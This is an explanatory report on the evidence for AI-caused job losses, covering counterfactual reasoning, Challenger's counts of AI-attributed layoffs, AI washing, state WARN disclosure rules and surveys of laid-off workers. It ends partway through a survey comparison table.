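# Anecdotes, Documented Cases and Evidence in the Debate over AI Job Losses

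## What it means to say that AI took a job

The debate over AI job losses is about how often AI puts people out of paid work, and how anyone could tell. It has grown since late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and offices began to adopt software that drafts text, writes code and answers customers. Employers have named AI as a reason for cutting staff, workers have described training the tools that they believe replaced them, and economists have searched employment data for an effect. These people often use the same words for different events, so two of them can agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about whether AI is taking jobs there.

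Saying that AI took someone's job means that the AI system caused the loss, and that the person would still have the work without it. To show this, it isn't enough that the company bought an AI system and then dismissed the person, or that the system can do the person's work. Both can be true of somebody who would have lost the job that month anyway.

In this report, displacement means that a worker loses a job, or a contractor loses work, because AI now does tasks that person was paid to do. The US government uses the term more broadly. In *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counts people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job they had held for at least three years because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. This definition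 does not mention technology, so a "displaced worker" in the government's figures may have lost or left a job for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The counterfactual

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same job if the employer, or whoever else adopted the AI system, had not done so. The statistician Paul Holland gave the idea a compact notation, building on work by Donald Rubin. Take one worker, *u*. Let *t* stand for the employer adopting the system and *c* for the employer not adopting it, and let *Y* be 1 if the worker still has the job a year later and 0 if not. For Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the effect of the system on that worker is the difference between two outcomes:

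$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$

If the answer is −1, the worker lost the job because of the system. If it is 0, the system made no difference, because the worker would have stayed in both situations or left in both. If it is +1, the system saved the job, for example by keeping a struggling firm open.

If an employer installed the software in March, nobody can observe the other outcome, in which it did not. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. No quantity of records removes it, though good records make some answers far more believable than others. People still infer causes every day. In Holland's example, someone who flicks a light switch and sees the light come on is sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. They would be less sure if the light had been going on and off by itself beforehand. Workforces resemble that faulty light, since companies hire and dismiss people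 all the time for reasons unrelated to AI.

A hypothetical call centre with 100 employees installs a system that answers routine calls, cuts 30 posts and attributes all 30 cuts to AI. Its records show that 12 of those posts moved abroad and eight were cut because demand fell. Those 20 posts would have gone even without the system, leaving 80 instead of 70, so AI accounts for the loss of 10 posts.

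All 30 are AI-attributed job cuts, meaning cuts for which somebody, usually the employer, gives AI as a reason, whether or not the reason is true. Presenting cuts made for other reasons as the result of AI is called AI washing. The employer's figure is three times the true number, because AI accounts for only ten of the cuts. It would also be wrong to conclude from the other 20 that AI had nothing to do with the cuts.

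The subtraction works only because the three causes in the example are assumed to be separate. In a real company they may not be. Suppose the software was an alternative to the foreign site, and without it the company would have sent 18 posts abroad instead of 12. Then 26 posts would have gone without AI, and the AI effect falls to four. Or suppose demand fell because customers were getting answers from the company's new chatbot. Then the eight posts lost to lower demand also count as AI losses, and the effect is 18.

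"Without the AI system" also needs a definite meaning. Holland stresses that a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative. One alternative is that a call centre keeps using staff to answer calls while its rivals automate, and perhaps loses contracts to them because they charge less. Another is that nobody has the technology. The counterfactual used here is the first, in which only the rivals automate. It also needs a date. If a post would have been cut six months later anyway, AI brought the loss forward by six months.

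*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can take on AI workers at 70 per cent of the human wage. It compares each run with one that has the same random starting point but no AI, which no real employer can do. Firms dismissed about 22 people per run, but human employment finished only about 12 lower than in the run without AI. Most of those dismissed were back in work by the end, while AI applicants won openings that people would otherwise have filled. When dismissals were banned, AI still left five fewer people in work, all through hiring. The workers are simulated, so the figures are not evidence about any actual economy, but they show that the number of dismissals and the effect on employment are different quantities, even when every dismissal and hire is known.

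### Six events behind one phrase

The ten posts at the call centre are the plainest form of displacement, because the system now answers the calls and the people who used to answer them are out of work. Losing tasks to a system is not enough to count as displacement, since a clerk who loses half of their duties may stay employed on the other half or on new ones. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) distinguishes between two ways firms can adjust, which are shifting their hiring towards other jobs and rewriting the tasks in the jobs they still offer. Workers whose jobs are rewritten remain employed, though the jobs may be worse.

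Contractors can lose work to AI without anyone dismissing them. For example, an agency that used to send a freelance translator thirty documents a month might now send her ten because software translates the rest. The agency may not send a letter or announce the change, so her smaller invoices may be the only sign of it.

An anticipatory cut is a job cut that an employer makes because it expects AI to do the work later, not because AI does it now. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) draw this distinction in the title of their article, *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance*. Such a cut can pass the counterfactual test, in a sense, since the worker might still be employed if managers had never heard of AI. But it is not displacement, because AI is not doing the work at the time of the cut. Colleagues may be doing it, or it may not be getting done. Anticipatory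 cuts are therefore an indirect effect of AI, and whether AI ever took over the tasks must be checked separately later.

AI can also lead to job losses indirectly, when an employer cuts staff to pay for investment in it. The software company Atlassian said in March 2026 that cutting 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment in AI", according to a Financial Times article in The Irish Times. A person who loses a job this way may have done work that no AI system can do, because the employer cut the job to free up the salary.

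A firm may also lose customers to AI products. If students cancel a homework-help subscription and ask a chatbot instead, the company that sold the subscription will shrink. Its accountants and recruiters will lose their jobs indirectly, since no AI does accounts or recruitment there. Its tutors do fall within the definition of displacement, because the chatbot now gives the explanations they were employed to give, even though it was the customers who made the switch. Competition between firms can also lead to layoffs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026) gives the example of an early adopter that outcompetes a rival and forces it to downsize. The layoffs then happen at the firm that did not adopt AI, where they are easy to overlook. The same piece notes that AI can create new jobs and businesses, which a list of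 layoffs will also miss.

The remaining event is a vacancy that an employer never fills. In 2025 George Kurtz, chief executive of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, wrote that "AI flattens our hiring curve" while announcing that the company would cut 5 per cent of its jobs, as Fortune (2025) reported. A flatter hiring curve means fewer future openings, separate from the dismissals in the same announcement. The applicant who loses out will probably never hear of it. An unfilled vacancy leaves one job fewer, but it is not displacement as defined here because nobody loses an existing job. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a bill from Senators Hawley and Warner, would require large employers to report the number of people laid off substantially because AI replaced their functions separately from the number of positions left empty for the same reason. Employers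 would also report hires and retraining due to AI, each as a separate figure.

*The AI Layoff Taxonomy*, a blog essay, instead lists seven kinds of "AI layoff". Two of them, cuts at a weak business and ordinary cuts given a fashionable label, need not involve AI as a cause. The last category may be the most useful, because it covers cases in which several causes operate together and no single one can be identified from the evidence. A large company can easily make three or four of these kinds of layoff in one announcement, so a single label for the whole round will often be wrong about some of the people in it.

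### Anecdotes, documented cases and statistics

An anecdote is a single story offered as evidence without the records needed to check it. The Irish Times article opens with one about "Lindsay", a strategist who had been at the software company Oracle for more than a decade when she learned by email that her role was among 21,000 cuts. She says that staff were under pressure to use AI and that "they were using us to train something" that would replace them. The article attributes the cuts to increased investment in AI. The first explanation is displacement and the second is a cut to free up money, and a reader cannot tell which happened to her. Nothing here suggests that she is mistaken. An anecdote can be true, and it can help an investigator decide where to look and what to ask for.

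A documented case is a single event whose employer, role, dates, AI system and reasons can be checked in records. One well-documented case is enough to show that displacement happens, and how. The worker's name need not be public, so Lindsay's case could qualify under a pseudonym, but it lacks material such as a dismissal letter, a description of the system, and some trace of who or what did her work afterwards. With records like these, an investigator can follow each step from the purchase of the software to the loss of the job, which the political scientists Alexander George and Andrew Bennett call process tracing. *George and Bennett on case study methodology* (2014) explains that the method looks for the intervening steps between a supposed cause and its outcome, which a bare correlation leaves out. At the call centre, that would mean finding out when the system went live, which calls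 it took, and whether the lost posts were the ones that had handled those calls.

A documented case cannot show how often AI takes jobs. That requires a statistic, meaning a count or estimate for a defined group of people, along with the size of that group. Fifty documented cases would be one in ten if the group had 500 workers, but one in 100,000 if it had five million. Collecting more cases does not solve the problem if nobody knows how many workers they were drawn from, or how many similar workers kept their jobs. Cases also come to light because somebody sued, complained or talked to a reporter, and people who do that are unlikely to be typical.

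Researchers get around Holland's problem, that nobody can see both outcomes for one worker, by comparing the average outcome among workers whose employers adopted a system with the average among workers whose employers did not. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the difference estimates the system's average effect, but it doesn't show which workers were affected. Of the 30 people who left the call centre, 12 held posts that moved abroad. Suppose the other 18 all answered the same kind of call. Each can truthfully say that a machine now answers calls like hers, but eight of them would have left anyway and ten would not. Unless the company had ranked them for dismissal, there may be no record that distinguishes the eight from the ten.

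### Exposure

Exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much people already use AI for it. It does not measure jobs lost.

People often misread exposure scores as forecasts of job losses. For the best-known version, in *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) rated a task as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs for it without loss of quality. They then added up the tasks in each occupation. If a lawyer could draft a contract in half the time, that task would be exposed. Her firm may respond by employing fewer lawyers or by taking on more clients, but the score is the same either way. Eloundou and colleagues state that their measure does not distinguish effects that help workers from effects that displace them. It also does not record whether anyone has adopted the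 software, so the invented call centre would have the same exposure score as a competitor that had never bought an AI system. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) notes that adoption depends on the beliefs and choices of workers and firms.

Headlines about these scores tend to leave out the qualifications. In *The Iceberg Index*, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI systems can technically perform skills worth 11.7 per cent of the wage value of the American labour market. They wrote that the index does not predict job losses, and compared it to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where the ground is at risk but not when it will shake. Fortune's headline (2025) said AI could "replace" nearly 12 per cent of the workforce, although the article explained that the index was not designed to forecast specific layoffs. That summer, Microsoft researchers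 published a study of which occupations might find chatbots useful, and Windows Central covered it under the title *AI threatens to eliminate 40 job roles* (2025). The researchers replied in Microsoft's *Applicability vs. job displacement* that the study "does not draw any conclusions about jobs being eliminated".

In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) call such scores "signals, not forecasts", and add that the 2023 ratings describe what one generation of models could do with a list of American job tasks. Economists can still use exposure to sort occupations into more and less affected groups and compare their employment. But Brookings warns that exposed occupations may also differ from the rest in how heavily employers over-hired during the pandemic, or in how easily people can work from home, and either difference could change employment regardless of AI.

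## What employers say in announcements and in legal filings

News reports that put a number on American jobs lost to AI often take it from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. Its published tally of announced layoffs goes back to 1989 and has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023. Between January and November 2026, US employers announced 692,510 job cuts and cited AI for 142,393 of them, or 21 per cent, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The firm records the reason an employer gives without checking whether it is true.

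### How Challenger counts

Each month the firm adds up announced job cuts and sorts them by industry, state and reason. According to CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges and publishes summaries of economic data, the tally draws on mass-layoff data from state labour departments. The firm also uses company statements, news articles and, in at least one case, a union's press release.

An announced job cut can mean dismissing a worker, closing an open position or withdrawing an earlier plan to hire, according to CME Group (2025). The employer may carry it out at once, later, or never. Counts of announced cuts may therefore include jobs that no one ever held. When a company announces a reduction spread over several years, Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the whole announced figure, according to a note in its *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026).

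The July report lists 25 reasons for job cuts, including AI, market and economic conditions, closings, restructuring and cost-cutting. The figures for these reasons add up exactly to the year's total, so each job counts under only one. If a company buys AI software to cut costs while its sales are falling, it has to choose one of three categories that fit.

Two entries from July show how the firm classifies job cuts. The payments company Visa announced a 7 per cent reduction and attributed it to an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work. The firm filed those cuts under AI. In the Bronx, the hospital system Montefiore eliminated 12 nursing posts in utilization review (checking whether care is necessary and covered) after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, while hospital leaders called that description "misleading". Datavant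 advertises AI tools, but the hospital had not made clear which product it was using. The firm filed the 12 posts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", its category for cuts that an employer blames on new technology while only alluding to AI.

The "possibly AI" category has only 12 entries for 2026, but in 2025 it held 20,219 cuts, on top of the 54,836 that the firm listed under AI. The cuts listed under AI in the first 11 months of 2026 were 2.6 times the total for all of 2025. Adding the "possibly AI" cuts to the 2025 figure lowers the multiple to about 1.9. Some of the apparent growth may therefore come from employers who hinted at AI in 2025 and named it in 2026. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in the July report that companies' messaging "has swung from hedging to aggressively citing it".

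Fortune (2024) reported that in its first months the AI category included both cuts where the technology had replaced tasks and cuts that companies made to free up money for hiring people with AI experience. Challenger told Fortune then that the count of 4,600 was "certainly undercounting", since AI was probably causing more job losses than employers admitted. As a measure of jobs displaced by AI, the count can therefore be too high or too low, and the errors won't necessarily cancel out.

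### An uneven year

The monthly figures behind the 2026 total vary widely. The table below combines figures from the firm's July report, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for June, CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* for April, CME Group for May, and Human Resources Director for the later totals. Subtracting one running total from another gives the figures for January to March and for August and September.

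| Period in 2026 | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 27,645 | 217,362 | 13% |
| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August and September | 7,423 | 96,162 | 8% |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

By the end of July 2026, employers had attributed 112,713 job cuts to AI. They attributed another 8,688 to it from August through October, then 20,992 in November. August's total of 3,462 was the lowest for any month since December 2025, when it was 142, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026). October's total was lower than August's.

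The number of job cuts that employers attributed to AI fell by 97 per cent between May and October and then rose more than sixteenfold in a month. These swings probably reflect when a few large companies published their plans and how they chose to explain them, since a steady takeover of work by software would be unlikely to produce such large changes. A surge or collapse in a single month is therefore very weak evidence of how fast AI is displacing people.

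AI's share of announced cuts rose nearly fivefold, from 4.5 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026, partly because total announced cuts fell by 41 per cent. The total fell largely because government had announced 292,294 cuts by July 2025 and only 20,752 by July 2026. If employers had announced as many cuts in January to November 2026 as in the same months of 2025, the 142,393 attributed to AI would have been 12 per cent of the total.

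Until recently, nearly all of these cuts were in technology, which accounted for 51,000 of the 55,000 that employers attributed to AI in 2025, CBS News reported. By July 2026, the firm had recorded only one AI-attributed cut in health care, of 39 jobs at a California telehealth provider. Technology companies may have adopted AI sooner than hospitals did, but many of them also sell it, which gives them an extra reason to tell the public that they use AI to run their own offices.

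### A plan that runs to 2030

In November the attributions spread to insurers and makers of consumer goods, and one company probably accounts for much of the rise. On 19 November 2026 Luc Reynaert, the chief product supply officer of Procter & Gamble, told investors that the company would cut the workforce that makes and distributes its household brands by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the target includes contractors, and that the company gave no headcount and did not say which plants, countries or types of job would be affected.

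Sellers applied the percentages to the 49 per cent of P&G's roughly 104,000 employees who work in manufacturing and got roughly 10,000 to 15,000 jobs. Trend's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026) reports that, according to an earlier company filing, 52,000 employees in 35 countries worked in the affected areas. Applying the percentages to that number gives almost the same range.

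Challenger's November totals suggest that it entered P&G's whole plan at once and assigned it to Ohio, where the company has its headquarters. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, mentions the plan under consumer products, where announced cuts reached 16,807, compared with 2,304 in November 2025. Cuts in Ohio rose from 1,380 to 15,790. Challenger assigns each cut to the place of the layoff or to the company's headquarters, depending on what the announcement states. If so, many of the jobs listed under Ohio would be in other states or countries, though they appear in a count of American job cuts.

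The firm probably recorded AI as the reason for P&G's cuts. Andy Challenger named P&G and the insurer Allstate as companies tying sizeable cuts to AI, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). The November totals also suggest this. Technology companies and insurers announced 12,660 cuts that month for all reasons combined. Even if all of those were due to AI, more than 8,000 of the month's AI-attributed cuts must have come from other industries, the largest of which was consumer products. If the firm attributed P&G's whole plan to AI, P&G accounted for between half and three-quarters of November's AI-attributed cuts.

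The company has four years to carry out the plan, may do part of it by not replacing people who leave, and may change its mind, so this does not mean that 10,000 people have lost their jobs. In the terms used earlier, these are anticipatory cuts, at least for work that nobody has automated yet.

The cuts also have more than one cause. P&G named AI among its reasons, but much of what Reynaert described was automation in general, which in a factory can mean machinery that uses little AI. Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026), a Dow Jones report, says the cuts are part of a continuing effort to lower supply-chain costs. Sellers adds that the company expects higher commodity prices to cost it about $1.4 billion after tax in fiscal 2027. P&G would have faced those costs without AI, and might still have cut some of the same jobs. To find out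 how many, an investigator would later need a list of plants, the systems installed in each, and the number of people working there before and after.

### The case for AI washing

Critics could say that P&G is describing ordinary cost-cutting in fashionable terms, a charge economists have made against employers in general. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, argued in January 2026 that companies were not replacing workers with AI on a significant scale and that some were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story". *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) argues that a company can make layoffs look like progress by saying that AI can do the work, when it would otherwise have to admit that customers are buying less or that it hired too many people during the pandemic. Fortune (2026) also warned that companies may cite AI vaguely to justify layoffs.

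There is some evidence that companies think about investors in this way. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune about research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced because share prices tended to rise on such news, but never carried out. Investors eventually noticed, and share prices stopped rising in response. More recently, CBS News reported that shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose about 600 per cent after it announced a pivot to AI. But Allbirds was changing its business, so the rise doesn't show how investors respond when a company attributes layoffs to AI.

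Cappelli also advises people to read past the headline. He said companies that seem to blame AI have often written only that they expect AI to cover the work. A company that makes such anticipatory cuts in good faith is not lying about its reason. People use "AI washing" for both premature cuts and false reasons, so it is hard to tell how much outright misrepresentation the critics are alleging.

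In Challenger's count, employers blamed AI for more than 54,000 job cuts in 2025 and tariffs for fewer than 8,000, which economists found hard to believe, according to Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*. They thought that tariffs, pandemic over-hiring and the pursuit of profit were likelier causes of many of the layoffs. The gap is suspicious, but the way Challenger counts may explain part of it. A company whose costs rose because of tariffs might mention only higher costs or a weak market, and Challenger would then count its cuts under one of those reasons.

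A motive to exaggerate makes an employer's claim weaker evidence, but it does not show that the claim is false. Suppose, for illustration, that AI replaced people in 100 out of 1,000 rounds of layoffs and that 90 of those 100 employers said so, while 405 of the other 900 blamed AI because it sounded better. Only about 18 per cent of the 495 claims would be true, but AI replaced people in just 10 per cent of all the rounds, so a claim would still make displacement somewhat more likely. Showing that a particular employer's claim is false takes evidence about that employer, for example that it had no AI system in use for the work, or that it had moved the work abroad.

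Employers also have a motive to avoid mentioning AI. Andy Challenger noted that naming AI can win over investors "while pushing current and prospective employees away". He also expects companies to word their announcements more carefully as regulation takes shape. Which motive is stronger presumably depends on the company and its audience.

Over-hiring, too, can contribute to layoffs alongside AI. A company can have more staff than it needs and also buy software that does some of their work. Rapid hiring in 2021 does not show how many people the company would have dismissed without the software.

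#### The productivity argument

Oxford Economics also proposed using productivity growth as a test, since it does not depend on anyone's motives. If AI replaces workers and output stays the same, output per worker rises, so large-scale replacement should show up as faster productivity growth. It found that productivity growth had generally not accelerated and had recently slowed. It concluded that the use of AI was still mostly experimental, though it accepted that gains from new technology often take years to appear.

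This is a good argument against mass replacement in 2025, but it can't rule out replacement on the scale of Challenger's figures. Roughly 160 million people work in the United States. If AI had replaced all 142,393 workers in the 2026 count with no loss of output, output per worker would have risen by less than 0.1 per cent, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in productivity. Oxford's analysis also dates from January 2026, so its data do not cover the year in which most of the AI-attributed cuts were announced.

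The test would work better on a single company. At the invented call centre, an investigator could measure the number of calls, the share that the system resolved without a person, and the number of staff before and after. If staff fell by 30 per cent and the system resolved almost nothing, the claim that AI had taken over the work would be hard to defend. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) makes a similar point when it says a plan that doesn't specify the work it redesigns looks a lot like cost-cutting.

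#### The Resume.org figure

In a survey by the careers website Resume.org, 59 per cent of firms reportedly admitted to this kind of framing. The figure does not measure the share of AI-attributed job cuts that are false.

A firm may stress AI because investors like to hear about it and still have replaced people with AI. A survey question about emphasis does not distinguish that firm from one that made the story up. The results also don't show what share of job cuts is affected, since one respondent may work for a company that cut ten people and another for a company that cut 10,000. They also depend on who answered, since a manager who handles recruitment may not know why the board ordered a layoff. At most, such a survey can support the view that favourable framing is common. To estimate how many claims are untrue, researchers would need to ask about particular layoffs and compare the answers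 with company records.

### New York's question

Employers explain layoffs to state officials as well as to investors. The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give advance notice of a mass layoff or plant closure, and some states have their own versions. Since March 2025, New York's Department of Labor has asked employers filing a WARN notice to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it must then name the technology.

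National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies filed layoff notices in New York in about a year, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation. Giella's December Newsweek article, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026), gives the same result for the first year. The employers cited reasons such as economic conditions, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, a sale of the business or relocation.

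People who doubt that AI is costing jobs can cite this zero as some evidence. If AI were behind a large share of New York's mass layoffs, and employers were trying to answer accurately, some of them would have ticked the box. But even if every employer answered truthfully and the 160 were a random sample of employers making large layoffs, the zero would not rule out a small effect. If AI had contributed to the layoffs at just under 2 per cent of such employers, there would still be a one in twenty chance of finding none among the 160.

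Those assumptions are doubtful. The state legislature did not amend the WARN statute when the department added the question, so employers may not know whether they have to answer it. The form also does not define "technological innovation or automation", so a company whose staff write code with an AI assistant may decide that it has not automated anything. National Law Review adds that employers may be unsure whether to report any contribution from AI or only cases where AI was the sole reason. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Newsweek that the checkbox will be only a checkbox until there is clear guidance.

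Many job losses would never appear on the form. The dispute over Montefiore's 12 nursing posts in New York is about the same question the department asks, but a cut of 12 people at a large employer is too small to require a notice. Employers also don't have to file one when a freelance translator receives fewer documents or a manager decides not to fill a vacancy. And a company can shrink slowly enough that it never has a mass layoff to report.

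An employer has little reason to tick the box saying that automation contributed to job losses. Doing so could upset staff, attract reporters and give a union something to quote. Leaving it blank carries little risk, because the question lacks clear legal force and is hard to enforce, and an official would need to know a good deal about the company to prove that automation had contributed.

New York's zero is only roughly comparable with Challenger's national figures, so the difference is weak evidence that employers tell investors one thing and the state another, though some may. One reason is that New York counts employers, while Challenger counts jobs. Another is that most AI-attributed cuts in 2025 were at technology companies, concentrated in states such as California and Washington, so fewer would be expected in New York. A proper test would compare what a company told investors about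 a layoff with what it wrote on the state's form about the same layoff.

### What newer laws would record

Legislators have begun to address some of these weaknesses, and California has gone furthest toward making employers disclose AI's role in job cuts. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 951, which requires extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). The requirement takes effect in July 2027. Giella reports that the state's Employment Development Department will have to publish a quarterly summary of technological displacements and study how AI affects hiring.

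Because the duty is in the statute, California employers will have less excuse than New York employers for treating the question as optional. But the bill doesn't change the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period or the penalties, as Littler notes. Small layoffs will therefore stay out of the data. Employers will also still decide whether AI caused a layoff, and one with several reasons for a cut may find that hard even if it wants to be honest.

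Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in June 2026, took effect in October. It requires employers to state in their WARN notices whether layoffs are connected to the use of AI or another technological change. A connection is a looser standard than a cause, so it could include layoffs that fund investment in AI or follow a reorganisation around it, as well as layoffs where AI took over the work. Connecticut may therefore record more cases than California for the same set of events.

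New York's legislature has passed a broader measure, the AI Labor Information Act. Under it, publicly traded corporations and businesses with more than 50 employees would report to the state every year, whether or not they had made a mass layoff. New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) lists what they would have to report:

- the number of employees displaced because of AI, and the hours of work lost to it;
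- new jobs and extra hours that AI created;
- positions that the business chose not to refill because of AI.

These annual reports would cover the small layoffs and unfilled vacancies that WARN notices miss. They would also show job gains, which Challenger's AI category and New York's current form do not. The state would publish the results by sector, region and size of business. On 27 August 2026, the bill's sponsors were still calling on Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it. Giella's survey of state rules in early December mentions only the existing WARN question for New York.

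The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would do something similar nationwide. It would cover federal agencies as well as large employers, and the Department of Labor would compile the answers into a public report. Representatives Steven Horsford, Sara Jacobs and James Moylan introduced a House version in June 2026, but it is not yet law. National figures would improve on separate state forms, provided that all employers used the same definition of an AI-related layoff.

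None of these measures alone would produce the records needed to check an employer's answer. A different New York proposal, the Automation Displacement Protection Act, comes closer. It would cover job cuts caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automated technology at businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in the state. According to National Law Review's summary, the employer's notice would have to describe the tasks it plans to automate and identify the company supplying the AI system. With those two facts, an investigator could find out whether the system existed, when it went live and whether it ever did those tasks.

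The same bill would give employers a strong reason to deny that AI was involved in layoffs. It would entitle affected workers to a 90-day transition with continued employment or equivalent wages, or to a place in a retraining programme. Wilful violations could bring penalties of up to $10,000 a day, and employers who broke the rules could lose state grants, loans and tax incentives for five years. An employer that blamed weak demand for its layoffs would avoid the transition costs unless somebody could show that AI was involved. Such a law might improve the records of cases that employers admit to, but also reduce the number they admit.

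## What workers report and what they fear

Workers know details of a layoff that an employer's announcement leaves out, such as what their tasks were, what their manager told them, and sometimes who or what does the work now. They seldom know how managers reached the decision. A survey of laid-off workers therefore mixes what employers told them with what they worked out for themselves. In one 2026 survey, 1 per cent of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason they lost their jobs, while in another that year, 53 per cent believed AI had played a part.

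### One per cent

The lower figure comes from a February 2026 Gallup survey of more than 23,000 US workers, including 660 who were unemployed after a layoff, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*. James and Pendell explain in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* that Gallup asked the laid-off group to describe the primary reason for their layoff in their own words. One per cent, or about seven people, named AI or automation. HRD's *Workers who skip AI tools are paying for it with their jobs* lists the most common answers as restructuring (15 per cent), budget cuts (11 per cent) and economic conditions (11 per cent).

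Seven is a small number to draw conclusions from, but a sample of 660 is large enough to show that the answer was rare. If the 660 were a random sample of people in their position, the true share would probably be between about 0.4 and 2.2 per cent.

James and Pendell caution that AI may have influenced some of these layoffs without the workers knowing. The word "restructuring" describes what an employer did but not why. If the invented call centre reorganised its support team around its new software, the people it dismissed could truthfully say they lost their jobs in a restructuring.

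Jim Harter, Gallup's chief scientist for workplace research, was surprised by the result. "They didn't just blame AI," he said. The Spokesman-Review compared the 1 per cent with the 40 per cent of announced cuts that employers attributed to AI in May, but the two figures cover different periods. Gallup interviewed people in February, and 80 per cent of the laid-off group had lost their jobs within the previous year, mostly in 2025. Employers attributed only 4.5 per cent of the cuts announced in 2025 to AI. Workers still named AI less often than employers did, but the gap is much smaller than in the newspaper's comparison.

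### Fifty-three per cent

Resume Genius, which sells software for writing résumés, published the higher figure. On 29 July 2026 it used the survey platform Pollfish to question 1,000 US workers aged 18 to 64 who had lost a job through downsizing, restructuring or budget cuts in the previous two years. In its *2026 AI Layoffs Report* (2026), 22 per cent of them said their employer had told them directly that automation had replaced their role. Another 31 per cent suspected AI was involved but had no confirmation, and 47 per cent did not believe it had played a part. The 53 per cent figure combines the first two groups, so more than half of the workers it counts only suspected that AI was involved.

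Suspicion also varied more with age than direct information did. Among workers aged 18 to 29, 39 per cent suspected AI without having heard it from their employer, compared with 25 per cent of those aged 46 to 61. In the younger group, 27 per cent said their employer had told them, compared with 21 per cent in the older group. Younger workers may have better grounds for suspicion or may just be more inclined to suspect AI, and the survey can't separate the two.

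Resume Genius is a vendor whose potential customers include people worried about layoffs, so it has a reason to publish a striking number. To its credit, it describes its sample, reports workers' suspicions separately from what employers said, and states that it cannot confirm whether automation was involved when employers did not mention it. Quoting only the 53 per cent figure leaves out these details.

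### Why the figures are so far apart

Suppose all 30 people dismissed from the call centre had watched the new system take over routine calls, but their managers told them the company was restructuring. Most would probably answer "restructuring" to an open question about the main reason for their dismissal. Most would probably also say they suspected AI had played a part if they were asked about it directly. The share blaming AI would therefore be near zero in the first survey and a large majority in the second, even though the workers' beliefs were the same.

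People answering an open question mention only what comes to mind. Mentioning AI in the question prompts people who would otherwise have left it out, but it also suggests the idea to people who had never considered it. The published results from Resume Genius include no "don't know", so respondents with no idea apparently had to say either that they suspected AI had played a part or that they didn't believe it had. Asking for the main reason also forces people to pick one cause when several may have contributed. When Resume Genius asked what reasons employers had given, and allowed several answers, the most common were cost-cutting (37 per cent), restructuring (31 per cent) and economic conditions (27 per cent), the same three that led in Gallup's survey.

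Wording explains the 22 per cent less well. Somebody whose employer said that automation had replaced their role would probably give that as the main reason, even without a prompt. Some of the difference may come from who answered. Gallup's group included only people still out of work, whereas Resume Genius accepted anyone who had lost a job in the past two years, including those who had found another. Resume Genius also ran its survey five months later, after employers had begun to cite AI much more often.

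These differences seem unlikely to account for a twentyfold gap, and a rough calculation suggests that 22 per cent is too high for laid-off workers in general. James and Pendell cite an official figure of 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026, which at a constant rate would mean about 45 million in two years. Even if only a tenth were layoffs of the kind Resume Genius asked about, 22 per cent of those would be about a million cases in which an employer told a worker that automation had replaced them. Employers publicly attributed about 168,000 job cuts to AI from January 2025 to July 2026. They may say more in private, but some respondents may also have remembered a vague remark about new technology as something more definite.

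In *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon (2026) describes a third survey, a YouGov poll of 1,250 employed Americans that he commissioned in July and August 2026. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job due to AI since 2023, and about 6 per cent said they had got a job that did not exist before AI.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
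| James and Pendell | 660 people unemployed after a layoff | Main reason for the layoff, in their own words | 1% named AI or automation |
| Resume Genius | 1,000 people laid off in the past two years | Whether AI or automation played a part | 22% said their employer told them so; 31% suspected it |
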